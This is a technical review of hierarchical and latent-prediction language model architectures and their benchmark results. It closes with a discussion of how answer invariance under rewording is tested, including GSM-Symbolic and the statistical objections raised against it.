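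In smaller models trained on children's stories, linear probes predicted tokens up to 20 positions ahead more accurately from NextLat's vectors than from those of the other methods. This result doesn't show that NextLat's models wrote more coherent stories.

### Taxi routes again

The taxi task directly tests state consistency and how models handle unfamiliar situations. Teoh and colleagues trained 48-layer models on the random-walk rides for six passes through the data. In their detour test, they replaced the model's chosen move with a random legal one 75% of the time.

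| Training | Valid rides | Compression | Detours completed | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% | 160.1 |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% | 57.7 |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% | 215.8 |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% | 52.7 |

The last column estimates how many dimensions the model's vectors effectively use. NextLat had the best or joint-best result on every measure. But multi-token prediction matched it on detours without improving compression. Joint multi-token prediction did slightly better on detours than next-token training, despite scoring only half as high on compression. Better compression is therefore not necessary for handling detours, at least as these tests measure them.

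Beckmann and colleagues later tested the released next-token and NextLat models, adding measurements of their internal activity:

| Measure | Next token | NextLat |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-test rides with only legal moves | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Adversarial detours completed | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Compression | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Next intersection found by probe | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Moves at which the model lost its place | 0.56% | 0.24% |
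| Position errors corrected within five moves | 91.2% | 77.4% |

NextLat's advantage on detours fell from ten percentage points to one. The random test forces any legal turn, including ones to which the model may assign a fairly high probability, whereas the adversarial test forces the least likely legal turn. Teoh and colleagues also limited their test to destinations at most 50 moves away by the shortest path, which probably helps explain their higher compression scores.

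The models in the second table have the same architecture, and both processed about 28.4 billion tokens, so a difference in training budget does not explain the results. However, each objective has only one trained model, and two runs with the same objective might differ by as much as these two models do. If the detour test used 1,000 rides per model, as in the experiment that reinforced the large model's position, chance alone would also typically produce a difference of nearly two percentage points.

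NextLat's internal representations improved more than its behaviour. It represented streets more clearly and made errors in tracking its position less than half as often as the other model, but it corrected a smaller share of them. Multiplying each model's rate of position errors by the share it failed to correct gives about 0.05% of moves for both. This calculation is rough because one error can last for several moves, but it suggests why the two models' rides were almost equally reliable.

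This is close to the comparison needed to show that structure makes behaviour more stable, but the result is mildly positive at best. Comparing several models per objective would show whether the small gains repeat.

### Adding a slower state

NextLat predicts several steps ahead by applying its predictor repeatedly, so a small error in one predicted vector affects the next. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds a second state that covers a longer stretch of text. An attention module combines the last $k$ vectors into a summary $u_t$, and another predictor estimates $u_{t+k}$ directly, without seeing the tokens in between. With $k = 3$, for example, it makes one prediction where NextLat would make three.

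HiLP keeps all of NextLat's losses and adds two more. One compares the predicted summary with the actual one, and the other trains an extra output head to predict the next token from both the ordinary vector and the summary. This creates a hierarchy of timescales during training. After training, developers discard the added parts and keep the ordinary transformer.

Once the added modules are removed, the summary can improve the transformer only if its loss affected the transformer's own vectors during training. The equations allow this for the loss on the predicted summary, but the description of the training procedure mentions this loss only as training the added modules. If it trains only those modules, the summary can't help the final model.

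Shi and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

| Training | Problems solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Next token | 8.77% |
| Multi-token | 9.21% |
| NextLat | 10.58% |
| HiLP | 11.33% |

The gap between HiLP and NextLat is 0.75 percentage points, or about one problem out of 164. The researchers generated 1,000 answers per problem, so luck in sampling answers is unlikely to explain much of it. But they report no error bars or repeated training runs, and a different set of problems could change the ranking. The evidence for an advantage over next-token training is somewhat stronger than the evidence that the slower state adds anything to NextLat.

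A more direct test compared tokens drafted by the predictor with the transformer's own choices. On code, the eighth drafted token matched the transformer's choice 34.0% of the time with HiLP and 23.4% with NextLat. At the second and third tokens, HiLP was slightly worse. This fits the aim of reducing errors over longer predictions, but the test measures agreement with the transformer, which may itself be wrong.

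### Writing the state down

A model can also keep a summary in its text instead of in its vectors. Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits of Reasoning*, using artificial languages generated from trees. In one, every node has a different colour from its parent, and the text consists only of the colours at the ends of the branches.

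Suppose there are three colours and every node has four children. If four neighbouring tokens are red, blue, red and red, their hidden parent must be green. That parent and its three siblings must all differ from the grandparent, so together they can have at most two colours. A model that uses only the latest few tokens may write groups under the same grandparent that imply green, red and blue parents. Each group is valid on its own, but together they leave no colour for the grandparent.

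Gaitonde and colleagues prove that when the tree branches enough relative to the number of colours, models with a limited context almost always produce an invalid text. For a related language with softer rules, a limited context gives the wrong overall statistics. Together, the proofs imply that the context must grow in proportion to the length of the text. The failure comes from lost information, so it would occur even if the model predicted each token as well as possible from the tokens it could see.

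A model that writes notes needs far less memory. With four children per node and six levels below the root, the text has 4⁶ = 4,096 tokens. To write the next token, the model needs only that token's place in the tree and the colours of the six nodes above it. When the model moves to a new branch, it keeps the colours that still apply and chooses new ones for the rest. The notes are in effect a belief state. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that such memory, which grows only logarithmically with the text's length, is enough to generate the language exactly.

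Transformers trained with such notes reproduced the language's true statistics with contexts much shorter than the text, while those trained without them failed in the way the theory predicted. But the researchers knew the hidden tree, so they could supply the right notes. The experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to write equally useful notes from ordinary text, where nobody has marked the structure.

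## Architectures with levels built in

Developers can build levels into the network itself. One part might process letters or words while another processes phrases, sentences or steps of a plan. But adding a level usually changes other things too. It adds parameters, may free up computation by shortening the upper part's input, and may come with labels that ordinary text lacks. A gain is therefore evidence that the hierarchy helps only if a flat model with the same number of parameters, computation and labels does worse.

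### Grammar trees from a parser

Transformer Grammars, which Laurent Sartran and colleagues introduced in 2022, write brackets for the grammar tree along with the words. For the sentence about the cats, the model opens a bracket for the subject, writes "The cats near the dog" and closes the bracket. It then combines the subject into a single vector. Later positions can attend to that vector but not to the individual words, so "dog" is not available as a separate noun when the model chooses the verb.

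These models beat ordinary transformers on tests of grammar and at predicting single sentences. They did worse on whole documents, where the model had to compress every finished sentence into one vector. A strict hierarchy can therefore improve agreement within a sentence while discarding details needed to predict later sentences.

Pushdown Layers, developed by Shikhar Murty and colleagues in 2023, are less strict. The model records how deep each word sits in the tree and uses this to adjust attention, so it can learn to skip a finished phrase without losing access to it. These models needed only a third to a fifth as much text as ordinary transformers to reach the same level of grammatical generalisation, and they predicted text about equally well.

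Tree regularisation (Nandi and colleagues, 2024) leaves the architecture unchanged. It adds a training loss that pushes the model's vectors to reflect the brackets that mark each sentence's phrases. Developers need the brackets only during training. Models trained this way did better on grammar tests than ordinary models, with less than half the training data.

In all three methods, the trees come from a parser, a program trained on sentences annotated by people. The language model therefore receives information that plain text doesn't mark, which may account for much of the gain. Tree regularisation supports this explanation, because it improves a model's grammar without built-in levels. Researchers have tested these methods only on models that are small by current standards.

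### Trees the network has to find

Plain transformers sometimes learn the tree-based rule for forming questions without a parser or any special design. The Tree Transformer (2019) is meant to make this easier by limiting attention to groups of words that grow from layer to layer. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (Ginn, 2024) tests whether the groups the Tree Transformer learns are useful.

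At each layer, the network estimates the probability $a_k$ that word $k$ and the next word belong to the same group. The probability that words $i$ and $j$ share a group is the product of the links between them, and the links get stronger with depth:

$$C_{i,j} = \prod_{k=i}^{j-1} a_k, \qquad a_k^{\ell} = a_k^{\ell-1} + (1 - a_k^{\ell-1})\,\hat{a}_k^{\ell}$$

where $\hat{a}_k^{\ell}$ is the new estimate at layer $\ell$. In "The cats sleep", suppose the link between "The" and "cats" is 0.9 and the link between "cats" and "sleep" is 0.2. The value for "The" and "sleep" is then 0.18, and the network multiplies the attention between them by that number.

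Ginn trained a Tree Transformer with the same dimensions as BERT-base and found that the links were close to 50% in the first layer, 75% in the second and 87.5% in the third. The formula gives these values if every new estimate is 50%, so the network barely distinguished between words to group and words to separate. From the fourth layer upwards, it worked much like an ordinary transformer.

The small remaining differences still produced trees, but the trees were odd. In simple sentences, the network joined "the" to its noun before adding the verb 93% of the time, as most linguists would expect. When an adjective came between "the" and the noun, the network joined "the" to the adjective first in 82% of cases, and it kept relative clauses together in only about 5% of cases. It may simply have tended to join the first two words of a sentence.

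Ginn then trained models to detect agreement errors. The training sentences fitted both the nearest-noun rule and the subject rule. One test used sentences where the rules disagree, and another used sentences with clauses nested 8.5 deep on average. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged sentences that do contain errors with the share of sentences with errors that the model flags. Half the sentences contained errors, so guessing would score about 50.

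| Model | Familiar sentences | Rules disagree | Deeply nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no pretraining | 95.9 | 67.4 | 56.1 |
| Tree Transformer, no pretraining | 96.6 | 66.1 | 55.9 |
| BERT, pretrained | 96.0 | 65.5 | 54.6 |
| Tree Transformer, pretrained | 96.2 | 66.7 | 57.4 |

The pretrained Tree Transformer beat pretrained BERT by 2.8 points on deeply nested sentences, but neither did much better than guessing. Ginn pretrained the Tree Transformer on only 51 million tokens, far fewer than were used for BERT, so a longer run might produce better trees. Earlier networks that received the correct tree as input did learn the tree rule. The difficulty seems to be finding the right tree, and the Tree Transformer's restriction on attention helps little with that.

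### Relations kept apart from items

The Abstractor, which Awni Altabaa and colleagues introduced in 2023, is designed to separate items from the relations between them. It compares tokens as ordinary attention does, but then combines learned vectors, called symbols, that don't depend on the tokens.

Suppose the first two places in "iac ilege iac" have the symbols (1, 0) and (0, 1). At the third token, the network compares "iac" with the earlier tokens and gives a weight of 0.9 to the first place and 0.1 to the second. The output is the weighted sum of the symbols, (0.9, 0.1). If the comparisons give the same weights for "ptest yi ptest", the output is the same. The symbol abstraction heads in Llama do something similar, but the training data produced their separation of symbols from tokens, and traces of the token remain.

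Abstractors learned from far fewer examples than ordinary transformers in tests such as sorting randomly generated objects. This is evidence that the design helps on tasks where only relations matter. Processing ordinary text also requires information about the items themselves, so developers have to combine the Abstractor with standard attention. The original experiments used small networks and mostly artificial tasks.

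### Chunks of letters

A spelling mistake can completely change a word's tokens. If "sleeps" is one token, "slepes" may become two or three unrelated ones. If a model reads bytes instead, which are single characters in English text, the mistake changes only a few of them. But the sequence becomes several times longer, and running a large transformer on every byte takes a lot of compute.

Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, published in December 2024, reduces the computation needed to process bytes by grouping them into patches. A small language model predicts each next byte, and a new patch begins where the prediction is uncertain. The last letters of "sleeps" are easy to predict from the first few, so they can all share a patch. A light encoder turns each patch into a vector, a large transformer processes these vectors, and a light decoder turns the output back into bytes.

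With eight billion parameters, the model roughly matched a token-based Llama 3 model trained with the same computation. On a common-sense test with corrupted spelling and capitals, it scored about eight points higher than a token-based model trained on the same data. This is a direct gain in invariance, but the hierarchy may not be its cause. A flat byte model would also receive every letter as input, and the patches mainly reduce the computation needed to process bytes.

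H-Net (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) learns where to divide the bytes during its ordinary training, without a separate model. It too was more robust to character noise than a token-based transformer, and it predicted text better with the same computation. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *ConceptMoE* that the H-Net experiments matched the models on computation but not on number of parameters, and that the models also differed in using bytes or tokens.

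### Chunks of tokens at equal cost

Huang and colleagues designed their model, ConceptMoE, to avoid both problems. It reads ordinary tokens and merges neighbouring ones into chunks. It also uses a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many feed-forward networks, or experts, but activates only a few for each token. The researchers could therefore use the computation saved by merging to activate more of the network, while keeping the total number of parameters fixed.

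The model decides whether a token starts a new chunk by comparing it with the previous token:

$$p_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(q_n, k_{n-1})\big)$$

where $q_n$ and $k_{n-1}$ are learned transformations of the two tokens' vectors, and a chunk begins when $p_n$ is at least 0.5. If the cosine is 0.6, $p_n$ is 0.2 and the tokens stay together. If it is −0.4, $p_n$ is 0.7 and a new chunk begins. The middle layers process one vector per chunk. The model then adds each chunk's result back to the vectors of its tokens, and the last few layers predict the next token.

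Huang and colleagues compared three models, each with 12 billion total parameters. The models used about the same amount of computation per token, except that the chunked models used less for part of the attention calculation.

| Grouping | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 35.6 |
| Every two tokens | 34.2 |
| Learned chunks, two tokens on average | 36.4 |

Because of these controls, this is some of the best evidence that adding a level can help on its own. But the gain is less than one point, and grouping tokens mechanically hurt performance. *Cola2* (2026) also found that the choice of boundaries matters. Its learned segments, at most four tokens long, beat random segments by 4.4 points and fixed-length segments by 8.2. The model with learned segments still scored lower than the uncompressed model (25.0% compared with 28.7%). It scored higher, at 29.4%, only when segments could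 be up to eight tokens long.

The ConceptMoE paper also reports a much larger gain, but its cause is less clear. When the researchers converted a trained model with 90 billion parameters, chunking with more active experts raised its average score only from 40.9 to 41.3. A second version, which also ran eight of its layers twice, reached 46.4. The comparison included no model that repeated layers without chunking, so repetition may account for most of the 5.5-point gain.

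Learned chunks can also make a model less stable. Many boundary probabilities were close to 0.5, so a small change in the kind of text could move them across the threshold, and the model then merged too many tokens. Huang and colleagues countered this by randomly flipping about 4% of boundaries during training, which raised the average score in one experiment from 28.9 to 30.0. Even then, a model with a target of 1.5 tokens per chunk averaged 1.81 on test material during its first stage of training.

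Chunking gave mixed results on long inputs. It raised a 60-billion-parameter model's score on a set of long-context tests from 49.4 to 51.7. The model's score for finding a fact hidden in a long text rose from 78.9 to 80.7, but its score for summaries and question answering fell from 63.7 to 59.0. These tests measure how well a model uses a long input, not how coherent it stays over a long output.

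Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Large Concept Models*, use a similar design with an average of four tokens per chunk. They report an average improvement of 2.69% on 12 benchmarks with the same computation during use as the baseline. The conference abstract of *Dynamic Large Concept Models* reports the same improvement with about 34% less computation, and these descriptions are hard to reconcile. Huang and colleagues add that the model had twice as many parameters as its compute-matched baseline. (Their paper lists Qu among its main authors, so this is not a rival's complaint.)

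### Predicting whole sentences

All these models still learn by predicting the next token or byte. *Large Concept Models* (2024), from Meta, describes a model that predicts at the level of sentences instead. A separate, already trained encoder turns each sentence into one vector, the model predicts the vector of the next sentence, and a decoder turns that vector into words.

Predicting the next sentence's vector is difficult because many different sentences could come next. Suppose "The cats slept" has the vector (4, 0), "The dogs barked" has (0, 4), and both are equally likely. A model trained to minimise the squared error will predict their average, (2, 2), which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. Meta's researchers therefore also tried diffusion methods, which generate one possible vector instead of the average. They trained a version with seven billion parameters and tested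 it on tasks such as summarising and expanding summaries.

Shi and colleagues note that this kind of model needs its own procedure for generating text. A sentence vector must also preserve every detail that matters, such as a name or a number, because the upper level has no access to the words.

### How next-concept prediction works

In next-concept prediction, a model keeps the tokens but also predicts the next concept. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method with a model called ConceptLM. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) then applied it to an 8.9-billion-parameter model based on the open-weight model OLMo 3 7B.

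The larger model has 16 layers that read tokens, a Concept Module of eight layers, and 16 more layers that write tokens. A "concept" here is the average of the vectors for four consecutive tokens:

$$c_m = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} h_{4(m-1)+i}$$

If the four vectors are (2, 3), (4, 1), (3, 4) and (3, 4), the concept is their average, (3, 3). The text is divided into groups without regard to meaning, so one concept could be "The cats near the" and the next "dog sleep in a".

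The model also learns a vocabulary of concepts. It splits each concept vector into 32 segments and keeps a codebook of 128 typical values for each segment. Entries from different codebooks can combine freely, so the 4,096 stored entries give 128³², or about 10⁶⁷, possible concepts.

To predict the next concept, the Concept Module reads the earlier ones and assigns a probability $\pi_n^s$ to each entry $e_n^s$ in the codebook for segment $s$. It doesn't choose an entry but takes the weighted average:

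$$\hat{c}^s = \sum_n \pi_n^s e_n^s$$

In a toy version with two segments of one number each, suppose the first codebook contains 1 and 3 and the second contains 0 and 4. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 to the two entries in each codebook, in that order, it predicts 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5 for the first segment and 0.75 × 4 = 3 for the second. The actual concept is (3, 3), so the squared error is 0.25.

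The model then adds the predicted concept to the token vectors. After reading tokens 1 to 4, it predicts the second concept and adds it at positions 4 to 7, where the upper layers predict tokens 5 to 8. The concept therefore helps predict the tokens it summarises, and the model never receives an average that includes a token it still has to predict.

Training combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{codebook}}$$

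The token loss is the usual one. The concept loss is the squared error between predicted and actual concepts. It also trains the lower layers to keep information that helps predict the next four tokens. The codebook loss moves the nearest entries towards the actual concepts. In the example, it would move the 4 towards 3.

The weighted average brings back part of the problem with predicting sentences, since two very different continuations can average to a concept that fits neither. The effect should be smaller here because the upper layers still have access to every earlier token and determine the final output. The Concept Module also has a mismatch similar to exposure bias, because it receives concepts computed from real text in training but its own earlier predictions during generation.

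### Does predicting concepts help?

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on eight billion tokens and compared ConceptLM with two controls. One was a plain model with two extra layers, to match ConceptLM's number of parameters. The other was ContextLM, a hierarchical model that has no vocabulary of concepts and no loss for predicting them. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

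| Original size | Plain | Two extra layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 40.6% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 42.3% |
| 774 million | 42.8% | 42.8% | 43.9% | 44.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 43.9% | 43.5% | 45.0% | 45.1% |

Both hierarchical models beat the plain model with extra layers, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the gain. ConceptLM beat ContextLM by only 0.1 to 0.4 points, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from having an upper level rather than from predicting explicit concepts.

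A separate experiment with a 160-million-parameter model removed the losses one at a time. The full model averaged 40.3%, the same architecture trained only on tokens averaged 39.6%, and a plain model with two extra layers averaged 40.1%. The concept loss helped, but the full model was barely better than the plain model with extra layers. Liu and colleagues also added concepts to an existing eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which then averaged 47.6%, compared with 47.5% for the original model after the same further training.

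The Intern-NCP Team trained NCP-ArchPreview on 5.73 trillion tokens. It reached OLMo 3 7B's final training loss after 51.3% of the tokens. After this first stage of training, its average benchmark score was 49.04, compared with 46.59 for OLMo, and it scored 45.26 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with OLMo's 39.27. After a second stage of training on more selective data, its average lead over OLMo shrank from 2.45 points to 0.59, and it was worse at programming.

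Those comparisons favour NCP-ArchPreview because it is larger than OLMo 3 7B. The team also trained better-matched plain models, but only for the first 200 billion tokens, about 3.5% of the full run. The table gives the models' size and computation as equivalent numbers of ordinary transformer layers. A layer in the Concept Module has as many parameters as an ordinary one but uses about a quarter of the computation, because it runs once every four tokens.

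| Model | Parameters, in layers | Computation, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 32 | 32 |
| Plain, matched for computation | 34 | 34 |
| NCP-ArchPreview | 40 | 34 |
| Plain, matched for size | 40 | 40 |

NCP-ArchPreview had a clearly lower training loss than the plain model that used the same amount of computation. Its loss was close to that of the plain model of the same size, but not lower. The design therefore seems to be an efficient way to use extra parameters. The Concept Module, some extra connections between layers and the concept loss each lowered the training loss when added, so the concept loss helped in addition to the architectural changes.

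The matched comparison measured only training loss, which can be a poor guide to benchmark performance. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a simpler way of choosing chunk boundaries reached a lower training loss than theirs but scored two points lower on benchmarks. The Intern-NCP Team found the same problem in the second stage, where three successive training recipes gave progressively lower losses but progressively worse benchmark results.

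The team also compared next-concept prediction with multi-token prediction in a smaller model. Over 150 billion tokens, predicting concepts lowered the average next-token loss by 0.0098 and took slightly less computation than the baseline. Predicting one extra token lowered the loss by 0.0065 and took about 16% more computation. However, the concept model had more parameters than the baseline, because it had 19 layers instead of 16.

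Better evidence that the model uses its concepts comes from freezing the rest of the network and training only the codebooks and the parts that predict concepts, which make up 17 million of the 8.9 billion parameters. Training these on mathematics raised the GSM8K score from 46.78 to 52.69 and slightly improved the average on general benchmarks. Training them on code raised the scores on all four programming tests, whereas training the whole network raised three and lowered the fourth by 22 points. Changing the concepts alone therefore changes the answers, and it may disturb existing abilities less than training the whole network.

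None of this measures coherence over long outputs. Liu and colleagues found that the gap in loss between ConceptLM and a plain model widened as training texts grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens. They describe this as an advantage in "long-range modeling". It shows that ConceptLM predicts real text better with a longer context, but the comparison doesn't test what happens after the model makes a mistake. NCP-ArchPreview was trained with a context of up to 8,192 tokens, and the team leaves longer contexts to future work.

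The built-in levels tested at the largest scale are byte patches, token chunks and concepts. The Byte Latent Transformer and NCP-ArchPreview have eight to nine billion parameters, and ConceptMoE has up to 90 billion, though it activates only a small fraction for each token. Designs with separate timescales have been much smaller, and the best known of them is not a general language model.

### Fast and slow loops

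Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in 2025. It solves puzzles such as Sudoku, mazes and the coloured grids of the ARC-AGI benchmark. It has two small networks, one fast and one slow. The fast network takes several steps, the slow one updates once using the result, and the fast one starts again with the new slow state. An outer loop then passes the whole state through the model again to refine the answer. The model has only 27 million parameters, and its strong results drew attention to its use of two timescales.

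ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested which parts mattered. When its researchers replaced the two networks with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score came within about five percentage points of the original. The outer loop mattered much more, since adding a single round of refinement raised the score by 13 points. Training on many altered versions of the puzzles, including the example pairs from the test puzzles, also mattered. Most of the performance therefore came from repeated computation and the training data rather than the hierarchy.

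The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced later in 2025, supports this interpretation. It uses one two-layer network with about seven million parameters to repeatedly update a draft answer and a set of working notes. It solved 87% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and about 45% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI, compared with about 40%. It still has two internal states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau explains them by what each one stores and sees no need for a hierarchy of timescales.

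### A controller for a trained model

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) added a slow level after ordinary training and found stronger evidence for it. They trained sequence models to predict the next action of agents moving through a grid, and of a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. Each agent had to visit coloured places in a certain order while avoiding walls. The training data didn't include which place an agent was heading for.

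Linear probes could nevertheless read the current subgoal, such as "go to blue", from the grid model's residual stream. The researchers then learned a matrix $U$ for each subgoal that changed the model's vector $e$ at every step:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

When the right matrix was active, the model headed for the matching place. Activating several matrices in turn let the model solve tasks that were longer than those in training and that combined the subgoals in new orders. The subgoal was readable from the middle layer to the last, but control worked best near the middle, where later layers could still turn the subgoal into particular moves.

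Those matrices required labels, so Kobayashi and colleagues trained a second network, the metacontroller, to discover subgoals without them. It keeps a code $z_t$ that determines the current matrix and updates it by

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde{z}_t + (1 - \beta_t) z_{t-1}$$

where $\tilde{z}_t$ is a proposed new code and $\beta_t$ is a switch between 0 and 1. If the old code is (2, 0), the proposal is (0, 4) and the switch is 0.1, the new code is (1.8, 0.4), so the plan hardly changes. At 1, the proposal replaces it completely. During this training, the metacontroller could see the whole sequence, including the future. It learned to keep the switch near 0 while an agent pursued one subgoal and near 1 when the subgoal changed, although nothing in the loss directly required rare switches.

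The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from rewards, on longer tasks that gave a reward only for completing the full sequence. The sequence model alone succeeded about once in a million attempts, so it almost never received a reward. Choosing codes instead of single moves makes the search far smaller. A hypothetical task with three subgoals, six colours and 20 moves per subgoal has 4⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves in four directions, but only 6³ = 216 possible sequences of colours.

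With this method, a new policy that could not see the future learned to choose the codes and reached a high success rate. None of the alternatives did so within a million attempts. One alternative used the same kind of metacontroller but had to switch codes at every step. It also succeeded fairly often at the start, but it did not improve from its rewards. Among these designs, this comparison gives the clearest evidence for the value of a slow level, because it removed only the ability to stay with a plan.

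The slow level also depended on what the sequence model had already learned. When both networks were trained together, instead of freezing the sequence model first, the metacontroller usually switched once at the beginning and never again, and reinforcement learning failed. Next-action prediction had apparently formed the subgoals, and the added level let the system select them.

Kobayashi and colleagues have not tested the method on language. Their tasks are built from separate subgoals, so there are correct moments for the metacontroller to switch. An argument or a story may not divide into such distinct parts.

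## Whether answers hold when surface details change

Most benchmarks that compare these architectures include each question only once, so we can't tell from a high score whether the model would give the same answer if the question were worded differently. Tests of invariance vary the wording and other details that shouldn't affect the answer.

Take the problem "Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and buys 2 more pens. How many pens does she have?"

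| Change | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Ana owns three boxes, each with four pens, and gets two extra pens. What is her total?" | 14 |
| New names | Tomás has 3 bags of 4 shells and finds 2 more | 14 |
| New numbers | 5 boxes of 6 pens, and 7 more | 37 |
| New order | "Ana buys 2 pens. She already had 3 boxes of 4 pens." | 14 |
| Irrelevant addition | "Her brother has 5 pencils." | 14 |
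| Translation | The same problem in Spanish | 14 |

Changing the numbers in a problem changes its answer, so this tests whether the model repeats the same calculation with the new numbers. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also adds typing errors and moves the same mathematics to a different subject. Some of its versions leave out a necessary fact, so the correct response is that the problem has no solution.

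A paraphrase can slightly alter the meaning of a question. A translated question also tests how well the model knows the second language, even if it represents some concepts the same way in both languages. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that changing the order of the premises lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by over 30%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

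### How average accuracy hides disagreement

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in five wordings and gets 90 right in each. Its average accuracy is 90%, but the number of questions it gets right every time depends on where the errors fall:

| Pattern of errors | Average accuracy | Questions right in all five wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten questions each time | 90% | 90 |
| Independent errors in each wording | 90% | about 59 |
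| A different ten questions each time | 90% | 50 |

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used up to five paraphrases of each benchmark question and found that the number of different answers models gave grew with the number of paraphrases. A test with only two wordings would miss much of this disagreement.

Language models often pick tokens partly at random, so their answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. A fair test of rewording therefore compares the similarity of answers to different wordings with the similarity of repeated answers to the same wording. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) did this with open-ended prompts and 42 models. The average similarity between responses was 0.821 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.781 when it was paraphrased, so rewording made little difference. But this measure compares the general meaning of responses,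 so it can rate two mathematical solutions as very similar even when they end in different numbers.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) used deterministic decoding, so the same prompt always produced the same answer. Models still often answered the original question correctly and a paraphrase wrongly, and in many other cases they did the reverse. These opposite errors cancel out in the average, so accuracy alone can't measure invariance.

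### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. In one original problem, there are 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, and the answer is 14. The researchers filled each template in 50 ways to make 5,000 questions, and tested 25 models. The prompts included eight worked examples, so even models without special training in reasoning wrote out their steps.

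They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and a set called GSM-NoOp in which the added clause was supposed to be irrelevant. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
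| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

(The published table gives several base models exactly the same scores as their instruction-tuned versions in most columns, which looks like a copying error. I have left those models out.)

Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names did. The two extra clauses make a problem harder, so the third column of scores measures more than invariance. The last column received the most attention. In one of its problems, a boy picks 44, 58 and 88 kiwis, and five of the last batch are smaller than average. Two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

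### The statistical objections

In a post for ICLR Blogposts, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that much of the variation was to be expected. If a model has a probability $p$ of answering each of $N$ questions correctly, and its errors are independent, the standard deviation of its number of correct answers is

$$\sqrt{N p (1-p)}$$

For GPT-4o, with $N = 100$ and $p = 0.949$, this is about 2.2. The standard deviation across the 50 sets of questions was 1.87, so GPT-4o's scores varied slightly less than this simple model predicts.

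They also noticed that the new questions could contain larger numbers. The template for the toy problem allowed totals from 100 to 500, while the original total was 62. They estimated from measured error rates on simple addition that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9-point drop the model showed across the benchmark. However, the estimate covers only one of the 100 templates. The same change made less than one point of difference for Llama 3 8B.

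Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results were not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that if only the names change, a solver that understands a problem should get the new version right whenever it gets the original right. Gemma 2 9B did not meet this standard. Comparing answers question by question is the better test of invariance, and larger numbers can't explain a failure when only the names change. However, an inconsistent answer doesn't show that a model lacks logical reasoning altogether. A model might find the right method but make a mistake applying it, or it might give two answers almost equal probability, so that a new name changes which one it chooses.

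Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open-weight models. They used a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2 \gamma + u_t$$

Here $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, $u_t$ is the adjustment for template $t$, and $\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question. For the original toy problem, $\gamma$ is about 5.1. It rises to about 7.6 if there are 300 toys in total and the three known groups contain 60, 50 and 40.

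Without the term for large numbers, the difference between original and new questions was significant for only eight of the 20 models, before any correction for testing so many models. Adding that term made the difference insignificant for four of the eight. The other models may still not have been invariant, since a test with 100 original questions can easily miss a small effect.

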